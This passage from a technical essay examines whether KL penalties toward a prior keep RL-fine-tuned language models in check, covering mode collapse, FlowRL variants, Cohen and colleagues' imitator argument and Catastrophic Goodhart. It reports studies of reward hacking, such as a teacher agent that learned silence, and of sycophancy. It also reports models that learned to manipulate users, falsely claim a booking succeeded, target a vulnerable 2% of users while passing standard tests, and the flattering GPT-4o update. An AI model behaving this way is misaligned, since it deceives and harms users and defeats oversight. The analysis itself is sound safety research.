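Dymetman demonstrates the effect on sequences of three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2, where a sequence passes if its first and last tokens match. Nine of the 27 sequences pass. The trained model's choice of last token depends only on the middle one, so it cannot check for a match. At β = 0.2 it puts 97% of its probability on the sequences 000, 111 and 222, and at β = 0.1 it puts 97% on 000 alone. With the smallest β, the largest difference between the probabilities that the model and the filter give to the same event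 is 0.67. Another model with the same restriction would reduce that difference to about 0.37.

The restriction, which Dymetman blames for this collapse, explains the drop from nine valid sequences to three, but the drop from three to one is a failure of optimization. A model that always passes can use only one first token for each middle token, so it can cover at most three valid sequences. It could still divide its probability among 000, 111 and 222 by copying each token from the one before. That model would be closer to the original than one that writes only 000, and both always pass, so it would score higher at every β.

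### When optimization stops short

Dymetman's own check supports the same conclusion. He repeated the experiment with a model that could represent the target exactly, and it still collapsed at small β. The steep gain from passing more often pushed the model towards a single answer early in training, before it could get close to the filter. Starting training from a solution for a moderate β greatly reduced the collapse.

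Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, derive a mechanism that could produce this. They consider plain gradient ascent on expected reward, in a model with one adjustable score for each outcome. The odds between two outcomes then change at the rate

d/dt log(p₁/p₂) = p₁A₁ − p₂A₂,

where A is an outcome's reward minus the current average. If two outcomes are equally good and better than average, the more common one grows faster simply because it is more common.

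Suppose a model gives two correct answers with probabilities of 30% and 20%, and one wrong answer the rest of the time. Solving the equation shows that the odds between the correct answers rise from 1.5 to about 4.8 when the model is right 99% of the time, and to about 13 at 99.9%. Bayesian conditioning on a correct answer would leave them at 1.5.

A KL penalty changes the optimum to the reward-tilted posterior and pulls the odds back towards it, so Sinha and colleagues go too far in calling the collapse inevitable under any regularization. But the pull is weak when β is small, and developers may stop training long before it has undone the early drift.

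### Which divergence does the code minimize?

GX-Chen and colleagues point out that a common explanation of collapse applies only if the model cannot represent its target. The explanation is that the reverse KL divergence is "mode-seeking", since it barely penalizes a model for missing part of the target. In their simulations, a flexible model matched a target with several modes whether they minimized the reverse or the forward KL.

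Each direction of the divergence has practical advantages. Dymetman notes that the reverse divergence to the filter is infinite for any model that gives wrong answers some probability, as ordinary language models do. The forward divergence is finite, so developers can train toward the filter directly if they can sample from it or approximate it. But *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) reports that a reverse penalty worked better than a forward one for training Qwen3-1.7B on mathematics, probably because the forward penalty kept the answers too random. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that reverse-KL training can improve one kind of answer without changing others, which may help a model retain what it has already learned.

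Using a forward divergence as the *penalty*, however, is different from minimizing the forward divergence to the posterior. GX-Chen and colleagues show that a forward penalty has its own optimum,

p(x) = β π₀(x) / (Λ − r(x)),

where Λ is a constant above the highest reward, chosen so that the probabilities sum to one. In the carpet example at β = 0.1, this optimum still gives the vague reply about 2.5% of the time, while the reward-tilted posterior practically eliminates it.

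Developers can end up with this other optimum by accident. They cannot sum over all texts, so they estimate the KL divergence from the model's samples. Let ρ = π₀(x)/π(x). One estimator, k1, is −log ρ, and another, k3, is ρ − 1 − log ρ. Both average to the reverse divergence, because ρ averages to 1 over the model's samples. But differentiating either estimate with the samples held fixed can give the wrong gradient, because this leaves out how changing the model changes which samples appear.

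For k1, the average gradient is then zero, so the penalty has no systematic effect. For k3, the average gradient is

E_π[ (1 − ρ) ∇log π(x) ] = −E_π₀[ ∇log π(x) ],

which is the gradient of the forward divergence D(π₀‖π). GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a widely used algorithm that compares several answers to the same prompt, penalizes each token with k3. GX-Chen and colleagues cite a 2025 analysis by Tang and Munos when they say that GRPO may have used a forward penalty while intending a reverse one.

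For example, suppose the original model gives heads and tails equally often, and the trained model gives heads 99% of the time. Per unit of log-odds, the correct reverse gradient is 0.045 and the accidental forward one is 0.49. But about 99% of the forward gradient comes from tails, and a group of eight samples contains no tails 92% of the time, so the forward penalty is strong on average but has almost no effect in most groups.

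Subtracting the k1 estimate from the reward, instead of differentiating it directly, gives the correct gradient of the reverse KL divergence when the samples come from the current model. Algorithms that reuse samples from an earlier version of the model must also reweight those samples. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines this weighting for each KL direction and estimator.

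### Training with little or no penalty

Many developers of reasoning models have stopped using the penalty. Dymetman cites two 2025 projects that advocate dropping it because it holds back models that reason at length. Lambert's examples, described earlier, include GLM-5 and the recent Kimi models. Some leading open models are therefore trained without the penalty, but these examples don't establish what share of developers have dropped it.

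Without the penalty, a pass/fail reward scores all correct answers equally. The posterior is then only one of infinitely many solutions, and the details of training determine which one the model reaches. Bengio and colleagues had warned that such ties would let a hidden process select between equally good answers.

A penalty with a tiny weight β makes the optimum unique in theory, but other models can score almost as well. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) states that a model's shortfall from the best possible score is β times its reverse divergence from the target. Suppose the original model has 100 equally probable correct answers to a question. Keeping only one of them adds log 100, or 4.6, to the divergence. At β = 0.001, this lowers the score by 0.0046 points, so the model still scores higher overall if giving up the other 99 answers raises its accuracy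 by half a percentage point.

### Methods that aim at the distribution

Several groups have tried to prevent collapse by training language models to match a distribution explicitly. *FlowRL* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) adapts trajectory balance, the GFlowNet condition described earlier. Its target is the original model's probability times the exponentiated reward, and a small added network learns log Z for each prompt.

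With Qwen2.5-32B, FlowRL averaged 48.4% accuracy over six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 43.3% for PPO and 38.3% for GRPO. Its advantage over GRPO shrank from 10 points to 3 with the 7-billion-parameter version, and on one of the six benchmarks it did worse than GRPO at both sizes.

In *GFlowRL*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) replaced FlowRL's learned log Z with random noise, and the average accuracy of the 7-billion-parameter model rose slightly. They conclude that the network that learned log Z contributed almost nothing except instability. In a FlowRL training log, 55 of 421 updates had gradients above a million. Their method estimates log Z from the answers already sampled for each prompt and limits the influence of outliers.

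| Method | Mathematics, average accuracy | Codeforces rating | Variety of answers (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 23.0% | 887 | — |
| PPO | 32.0% | 1403 | 1.15 |
| GRPO | 32.5% | 1314 | 1.21 |
| FlowRL | 35.6% | 1549 | 2.64 |
| FlowRL with random log Z | 36.2% | — | — |
| GFlowRL | 40.9% | 1646 | 3.93 |

The mathematics results are for Qwen2.5-7B, and the ratings on Codeforces, a competitive programming site, are for another 7-billion-parameter model. A language model judged the variety. GFlowRL also trained stably on a 235-billion-parameter model, where it averaged 83.4% and GRPO averaged 82.4%. FlowRL failed to converge on that model.

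Random noise can succeed here because any number that does not depend on the answer cancels out of the average gradient, if the answers come from the current model and have similar lengths. The noise therefore leaves the direction of training unchanged on average, so the experiment does not show that FlowRL had stopped training the model toward its target.

What that target is depends on another detail. Both methods divide the log-probability of an answer by its length, to keep long answers from destabilizing training. Setting FlowRL's loss to zero then gives

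log( π(x) / π₀(x) ) = length × ( 15 r(x) − log Z ),

where r(x) is the reward after rescaling within the group. If every answer had 1,000 tokens, this would be a reward-tilted posterior with a temperature of 1/15,000 instead of 1/15. With pass/fail rewards, correct answers would still keep their prior odds. With graded rewards, the exact solution would almost always choose the highest-scoring answer. Liu and colleagues call the length correction a mild approximation when answers have similar lengths, but it greatly changes the temperature. They also caution that identifying the solution does not guarantee that training converges to it.

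### Does FlowRL still seek single modes?

Zhu and colleagues say that FlowRL covers many modes, while reward maximization settles on one. In *Beyond Mode Collapse*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) object that FlowRL still minimizes a reverse divergence and so still tends to seek a single mode. FlowRL does use the reverse direction, because Zhu and colleagues can sample from the model but not from the target. Apart from the length correction and other stabilizers, their objective is therefore KL-regularized reinforcement learning at a moderate temperature, and the real contrast is with training that uses a tiny KL penalty or none.

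The reverse direction alone does not settle the dispute, since a flexible model could still match a target with many modes. Small tests with known targets are more informative, and FlowRL did badly in two of them. Sinha and colleagues used a grid with several equally good regions, and both GRPO and FlowRL put most of their probability on one. Liu and colleagues used a target with three bell-shaped clusters, and FlowRL was too broad instead of too narrow, with samples spread almost uniformly.

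Li and colleagues' alternative, DMPO, adds a second term to GRPO that pushes the model's relative probabilities for each group of sampled answers towards their exponentiated rewards. They describe this term as approximating a forward divergence, but they minimize squared error for stability. The term can protect only answers that the model still produces, because each group is sampled from the model.

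On hard puzzles such as finding short routes, DMPO's solutions reached 43.1% of a reference solver's quality, compared with 38.9% for FlowRL and 38.4% for GRPO. On mathematics, DMPO averaged 44.5%, GRPO 42.5% and FlowRL 40.2%, so FlowRL scored below GRPO, contrary to Zhu and colleagues' results. When Li and colleagues used the distribution-matching term without GRPO, the puzzle score was only 38.5%. They report that DMPO's outputs had lower entropy than GRPO's, so the improvement is hard to attribute to a broader distribution.

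Sinha and colleagues instead divide each outcome's reward by how often that outcome appears in the group. This cancels the advantage of common outcomes, so the model settles on giving each outcome a probability proportional to its reward. On the two-dimensional grid, the method's distance from the target was 0.003, compared with 0.028 for both GRPO and FlowRL. In four dimensions the improvement was much smaller, from 0.00052 to 0.00037. Like GX-Chen and colleagues' bonus, the method removes the original model's preferences among equally good outcomes, so it does not target the same posterior as KL-regularized training.

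The experiments on full-sized language models measure accuracy and variety, not distance from the posterior. A model can improve on both while moving away from the posterior, and the distance is hard to calculate because the normalizing constant Z is unknown.

### When a safety proof covers only the target

A trained model can have a small average divergence from the posterior and still give a rare event far too much probability. Suppose the exact posterior would produce a dangerous answer once in a million times, while the trained model produces it once in a hundred and otherwise keeps the posterior's proportions. The reverse divergence is 0.08, which at β = 0.01 lowers the training objective by only 0.0008. The forward divergence is smaller still, about 0.01, because it mainly penalizes a model for giving too little probability to answers the posterior favors. A proof that the target is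 safe would not rule out this ten-thousandfold increase in dangerous answers.

Collapse also removes the caution that a posterior is meant to provide. In the survey example, the target gives the two directions of influence equal probability, so a GFlowNet that collapsed onto one of them would be overconfident.

Such an error breaks consequence-invariance if the two collapsed possibilities were counterparts under a relabeling, but it need not mean that the system prefers an outcome, because random initialization might have determined which possibility remained. The error is more worrying if it results from training that rewards certain effects, because such training pushes the model towards outputs that cause them. To extend a safety claim from the posterior to the network, developers would need to limit how often the network makes dangerous errors and show that nothing in training favors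 them. LawZero attempts this with a theorem that covers all predictors at a given loss, but the theorem relies on quantities that nobody can yet compute.

The experiments above are only indirect evidence about LawZero's Predictor, because they trained models on rewards, while the Predictor would learn from recorded data. It would not be drawn towards a few high-scoring answers, as models trained with a small β are. It could still fail to match its posterior for the other two reasons, limited network size and finite training.

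## Does staying close to a predictive model keep reward-seeking in check?

Suppose training reaches the reward-tilted posterior, which multiplies each reply's prior probability by its exponentiated reward. A model that imitates people seldom urges anyone to take drugs, so one might hope that the tiny prior probability of such replies keeps them rare after fine-tuning, even if the reward favors them.

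The prior helps only if it makes harmful behavior very improbable, the reward can't take extreme values, and the temperature β is not too low. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, Z is at least 1, so the target can raise the probability of any type of output by a factor of at most exp(1/β). If the original model writes something harmful once in a million replies, the target does so at most 2.7 times in a million at β = 1, and at most 2.2% of the time at β = 0.1. At β = 0.05 the maximum factor is 485 million, so the bound gives no protection.

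### Why an imitator leaves room for behavior its model would never show

The prior in fine-tuning is a model that imitates people. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that the difference between the imitator and the people it imitates can make a KL penalty fail, even if the imitator's inference is perfect. The agent in the paper maximizes reward within a KL budget, measured against a Bayesian imitator of a trusted person. The imitator's hypotheses are all the computer programs that might describe how the person acts. As in the Scientist AI proposal, each extra bit of length halves a program's prior probability, and the imitator averages the programs' predictions, weighted by posterior probability.

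Adding an instruction to any of these programs can make it start maximizing reward when event E first happens. The altered program makes the same predictions as the original until then, so data from before E cannot favor either one. If the instruction takes 25 bits, the altered program keeps at least 1/2²⁵ of the original's weight, about 1 in 34 million. This is true of every program, so once E happens the imitator must give reward-maximizing behavior at least that much probability, even if the person would never behave that way.

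If an agent switches to this behavior after E, its KL divergence from the predictive model increases by at most 25 × log 2, or about 17 nats (the unit when logarithms are natural). This limit applies to the total increase, however long the behavior continues, because the altered programs also predict everything the agent does afterwards. The length of the instruction depends on how much code it takes to describe the event, the reward and how close to the optimum the agent should get. Adding up rewards takes very little code.

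More data about the person barely helps. The amount of data does not appear in the bound, and its only effect is to make unprecedented events harder to describe. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest unprecedented event grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this to self-driving cars, which keep meeting new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

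The direction of the KL divergence also matters. Suppose a person never presses a certain button, while the imitator and the agent each press it 1% of the time. The divergence from the person to the imitator is only 0.01, so the imitator has learned well. The divergence from the agent to the imitator is zero, so the agent satisfies any KL budget. But the divergence from the agent to the person is infinite, because the agent sometimes does something the person never does.

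The imitator in this argument is an exact posterior given recorded data. It does not optimize for reward, and the problem arises only when a second likelihood, the exponentiated reward, reweights its predictions.

The theorem proves that a policy with nearly maximal reward exists within the budget, but not that training would find it. The result is a safety problem only if nearly maximal reward requires dangerous behavior, such as taking control of the reward signal, and the agent is capable enough to discover that. The imitator is also idealized, and no computer can run it exactly.

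### The teacher who stopped talking

Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument on a language model. An agent played a teacher in a written conversation with a student. The open base model Mixtral-8x7B wrote the student's lines and also served as the prior for the teacher's lines. After each student reply, the agent received a reward between 0 and 1, based on how positive a sentiment classifier rated the reply.

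The researchers first tried a fixed KL penalty per token. Either the agent found a strategy so rewarding that the penalty did not restrain it, or the penalty was so strong that the agent never learned. They then built a network that could not exceed a total KL budget, which they set at 10 or 20 nats for a 256-token conversation.

With both budgets, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then tended to say nothing back, and the classifier scored an empty reply as neutral, worth 0.5. The 20-nat agent also switched from double to single spacing to fit in more rewards. Both agents used most of their budget on the first few replies. Once a transcript contains several silences, Mixtral predicts more of them, so staying silent uses almost none of the remaining budget.

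GPT-3.5 compared pairs of transcripts and chose the original model's teacher over the 10-nat agent 85% of the time and over the 20-nat agent 89% of the time. Doubling the length of the conversation without changing the total budget halved the average divergence per token, but the 10-nat agent was silent about as often as before, and the 20-nat agent was silent more often. The researchers conclude that developers should count the total divergence rather than the divergence per token.

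A budget of 10 nats corresponds to a probability of about 1 in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even 1 in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly answers a student with silence. If they are right, the agent is further from human teachers than from the model that imitates them, as the theory predicts. The experiment does not test their claim that strategies are simple *because* they maximize reward, since silence would be a simple strategy whatever the reward was.

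The score depends on the student's reaction, so the target favors an outcome and not just a way of writing. If students responded to silence with angry messages, silence would lose its advantage. The student was a language model, though, so the outcome was simulated.

### Asking for help, and what it costs

Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the Bayesian imitator with a pessimistic one. It keeps a set of the most probable hypotheses about the person and gives each action the lowest probability any of them assigns it. If three hypotheses give an action probabilities of 20%, 15% and 0%, the pessimistic imitator gives it 0%.

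As long as the true description of the person is in the set, the pessimistic imitator never gives an action more probability than the person does. Any policy within a given KL budget of the imitator is therefore within the same budget of the person's own policy. The researchers summarize the change as moving from "don't do anything I wouldn't do" to "don't do anything I mightn't do".

When the hypotheses disagree, the pessimistic probabilities add up to less than one, and the agent stops to ask a human for help with the remaining probability. An earlier proof shows that the cube of the probability of asking, summed over all time, is finite, so requests eventually become rare. But nobody knows how to compute such an imitator or approximate it well, so the proposal is untested. Several separately trained models could stand in for the set of hypotheses, but the researchers hesitate to recommend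 this where a catastrophe is possible, because the models might all miss the same possibility.

The remedy also limits what the agent can achieve. A commenter on the LessWrong page for *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* wrote that the plan seems to work until someone wants an AI to do something they couldn't do themselves. Another argued that we can often recognize a good result, such as a cure for malaria, even if the steps to it are unlike anything a person would try. A third was less sure that we can judge rewards in more situations than we can describe normal behavior, since a situation familiar enough for one may also be familiar enough for the other. Cohen and colleagues accept the limitation and describe their aim as "non-catastrophic, decently-superhuman performance".

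### Rare but enormous scoring errors

Even a perfect prior cannot make up for a reward with enormous errors. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, write the reward as U = V + X, where V is the true value of an output and X is the scorer's error. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

Their result depends on how quickly extreme scores become rare. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential, so that e^(tx) × P(X > x) goes to infinity for every positive t. Kwa and colleagues prove that if U is heavy-tailed under the original model, then for any average reward and any KL budget above zero, some policy reaches that reward within that budget. If V is light-tailed, the gain in true value shrinks to zero as the budget does. So when errors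 are heavy-tailed and values are light-tailed, a policy can earn an arbitrarily high reward without being any more useful than the original model.

For example, suppose some texts of average quality get an undeserved score of t, and a policy raises their total probability to 10/t. Average reward rises by about 10, while average true value stays the same. The KL cost depends on how rare these texts were in the original model:

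| Undeserved score t | New probability | KL if they had probability 1/t³ | KL if they had probability e^(−t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.02 | 10.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

In the heavy-tailed case, larger errors are cheaper to exploit. In the light-tailed case, the same gain in reward always costs about 10 nats.

"Catastrophic" here means that optimization achieves nothing, not that it causes a disaster, because a policy with almost no divergence from the original model behaves almost exactly like it. The Bayesian reading also fails when the reward is heavy-tailed, because Z is then infinite at every temperature and there is no reward-tilted posterior. Z is finite for a real model with a limited text length, since it can write only finitely many texts, but one absurdly high score can still dominate Z, as in LawrenceC's example of the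 adversarial sentence. Capping the reward prevents this but can distort the goal if real payoffs are extreme, as they are in stock trading.

Kwa and colleagues found no clear evidence of heavy tails in the two open reward models they examined. Scores for 16,000 texts written by a Llama model roughly followed a bell curve. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. Producing the best sequence 1% of the time would add about 13 nats of KL divergence from the original model and raise the average reward by less than 0.03.

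Light-tailed errors guarantee good results only if they are also independent of true value, which is doubtful in practice. For example, a scorer might be accurate for excellent and terrible texts but very noisy for mediocre ones. The highest scores then go mostly to mediocre texts that the scorer overrates by chance, so selecting more strictly for a high score does not find excellent ones.

### What measurements of over-optimization have found

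*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of people's real preferences and optimized language models against imperfect copies of it. As the KL divergence from the original model grew, the gold score first rose and then fell. Adding a KL penalty raised the copy's score at a given divergence but did not measurably improve the gold score. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula relating gold score to divergence fits methods without a separate reward model, such as direct preference optimization.

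More recent work connects the safe distance to the amount of data behind the reward. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, model the true rewards of possible responses as independent draws from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. They prove that no policy can improve on the original model by more than

σ √( 2 × min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } ),

where K is the KL budget, M is the number of human comparisons, and p is the fraction of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The first term gives the familiar square-root growth with KL. The second is a ceiling that no additional KL can lift.

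If p is 1% and there are 300,000 comparisons, the ceiling is about 4.2σ, which takes at least 8.7 nats to reach. A hundred times as many comparisons would raise it only to 5.2σ. If the policy moves further from the prior than the number of nats needed to reach the ceiling, there is no information that could justify the extra movement.

Aouad and colleagues tested the predicted growth with up to 300,000 comparisons, using a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the source of true preferences and training smaller models to imitate it. Their formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in performance. This gives developers a reason to set the KL budget according to their data, but the formula assumes that the comparisons reflect what people really want. If annotators share a preference for flattery, more comparisons would not correct it.

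### When the reward favors agreement

*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to endorse a user's beliefs even when those beliefs are wrong. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out when the reward-tilted posterior increases it. Let m₁ be the average of exp(r/β) over the original model's replies that agree with a false claim, and m₀ the average over its replies that correct it. In effect, they show that the posterior multiplies the odds of agreement by m₁/m₀, so sycophancy increases exactly when m₁ is larger than m₀.

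A higher average reward for corrections is not enough to prevent this. Suppose the original model agrees half the time, and every correction scores 1. Agreeing replies score 0, except for the 1% that are charming enough to score 5. At β = 1, the target agrees 48% of the time, slightly less than the original model. At β = 0.5, it agrees 97% of the time, because the few charming replies get most of the probability.

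Shapira and colleagues measured how often rewards favor agreeing with the user over correcting them. They took prompts in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model, and generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each. Public reward models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score on about 30% to 40% of the prompts. When the researchers sampled several replies and kept the one with the highest score, agreement rose on those prompts and fell on the others.

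In this study, the prior is an instruction-tuned model, and the likelihood is the exponentiated score of a frozen reward model. The score predicts whether annotators would approve of a reply, not how the user who receives it will respond. The results therefore show a preference for a kind of text, although people's reactions to earlier texts may have produced that preference.

Shapira and colleagues also derive the smallest correction that stops the increase. Developers would subtract β log(m₁/m₀) from the reward of replies that agree with a false claim, when that number is positive. This returns agreement to its original rate and otherwise keeps the target as close as possible to the uncorrected one. Developers would need a reliable way to detect agreement, which a model under training might learn to fool, and the researchers have not tested the correction itself.

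### Training on simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models on feedback from simulated users. Other language models played the users and rated each conversation positive or negative. The prior was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a safety-trained model that at first behaved well in nearly all the test situations. The training method, KTO, makes highly rated replies more probable and poorly rated ones less probable. The researchers repeated it over several rounds, each time with new conversations from the latest model. Like conditioning on a fixed reward, this process reweights a model's replies by the approval they receive, though the two are not exactly equivalent.

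The researchers wrote four kinds of scenario, with 128,000 different openings:

| Scenario | What earned good ratings | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Support for a harmful desire | To encourage drug use, theft or violence |
| Booking a ticket with a broken tool | Not hearing about the error | To claim success, or talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice on a risky action | A good experience after taking it | To leave out the risks so that more users took it |
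| Politics | Agreement | To endorse even extreme views |

These behaviors appeared within a few rounds, so the safety-trained prior did not prevent them for long. In another version of the therapy scenario, only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognize these users from their descriptions and gave harmful encouragement only to them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference between this model and the original.

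The advice scenario is the clearest example of a target that favors an outcome. The simulated user gave the rating after deciding what to do, so replies that led the user to take the harmful action received higher ratings. The therapy scenario is closer to a target that favors agreeable text, but even there the model's behavior depended on how each type of user would react, which a general preference for warm language would not explain.

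It is less clear whether the trained model itself aims at these outcomes. Some of its written reasoning described manipulating users, usually for their supposed benefit. But such reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answers, and Williams and colleagues draw no firm conclusion from it.

Countermeasures had mixed results. Harmful behavior in the therapy scenario persisted even when up to 75% of the training data came from safety datasets. Using another language model to screen out harmful conversations before training often helped, but in the booking scenario the trained model stopped lying and instead steered users away from booking, which is harder to detect. Similar harms appeared in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

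The main objection is that none of the users were real. Williams and colleagues concede that some of their scenarios, including the advice scenario, are unrealistic. They argue that the 2% result makes this less important, because only a small minority of real users would need to give such feedback.

### Training on real users' reactions

A real-world project at Meta had milder results. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on a million examples from the Meta AI chatbot to predict whether users would give a reply a heart emoji, called a Love Reaction. They then fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on a combination of this score and separate scores for helpfulness and safety, with a KL penalty.

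They compared three versions, which gave the Love score a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3, in live use with at least a million prompts each. Compared with a weight of 0, a weight of 0.1 raised the rate of Love Reactions by 9.7% and lowered the helpfulness score by 4%. A weight of 0.3 raised the rate by 28% and lowered the helpfulness score by 16%. Love Reactions are rare, so the 28% increase was only from about 0.10% to 0.13% of replies.

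The most visible change was a more cheerful tone. The model also learned to say goodbye more often. Users often leave a heart at the end of a conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to have received one. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.7% to 2.0% at the lower weight and 2.8% at the higher one. At the higher weight, the model sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to users who were still typing.

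The prior was the instruction-tuned Llama model, and the frozen reward model scored a predicted reaction, not the user's actual one. The repeated goodbyes suggest that the trained model favored text that resembled previously successful text, rather than trying to please the person in the conversation. Han and colleagues do not report the targeted manipulation that appeared with simulated users, but average reaction rates and a manual reading of examples could easily miss behavior aimed at 2% of users.

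### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it within days because it was too sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. OpenAI's shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

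The prior was a model that OpenAI had already fine-tuned on example answers, and the new part of the likelihood rewarded user approval. OpenAI does not report whether it used a KL penalty, or whether it used the ratings directly or through a model that predicted them. The episode therefore shows that flattery can increase when a reward is based partly on users' reactions, but not how well a KL penalty restrains that flattery. Because several things changed at once, we also can't isolate the effect of the ratings.

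Some expert testers thought the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users in a small trial liked it. Choosing a version by its effect on users is also a form of training on consequences that LawZero's rules would forbid for the Predictor. This kind of selection can favor flattery even if the fine-tuning reward does not. OpenAI has since said it will treat problems such as deception and unreliable behavior as reasons to block a release, even if trial users are pleased.

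### Where the prior does limit harm

Cohen and colleagues show that, despite these failures, a KL penalty is better than a limit on total variation distance, the largest difference in probability that two policies give to any event. With a limit of 1%, an agent could take a disastrous action 1% of the time even if the prior matched the trusted person exactly and that person would never take it. A KL penalty would be infinite for any policy that gave that action a nonzero probability.

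A prior that strongly favors the truth also limits sycophancy. In Shapira and colleagues' formula, a reward that triples the odds of agreeing with a false claim raises the probability of agreement to 75% if the original model agrees half the time, but to only 0.3% if it agrees 0.1% of the time.

The most direct experimental evidence concerns *emergent misalignment*, in which training a model on a narrow harmful task, such as writing insecure code, makes it behave badly in unrelated conversations. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, fine-tuned models on harmful examples from coding, law, medicine and security. A penalty for diverging from the original, well-behaved model was quite effective at preventing the wider misbehavior, and the answers stayed coherent. The likelihood in this experiment measured how closely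 the model matched fixed example answers, rather than how anyone reacted to new ones.

The penalty also kept models from learning the narrow task itself and made them worse at learning a harmless arithmetic task that required answers unlike the original model's. Mixing in carefully chosen examples of good behavior worked better overall. Kaczér and colleagues cite earlier work in which the misbehavior returned after a little more training without the penalty.

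In that experiment, the wider misbehavior was a side effect that the training examples did not require, so a model could avoid it and still fit many of them. Under user feedback, the harmful reply was often the one that earned the reward. To prevent that reply, a KL penalty has to outweigh the reward, and a penalty that strong may also prevent much of the learning developers want.
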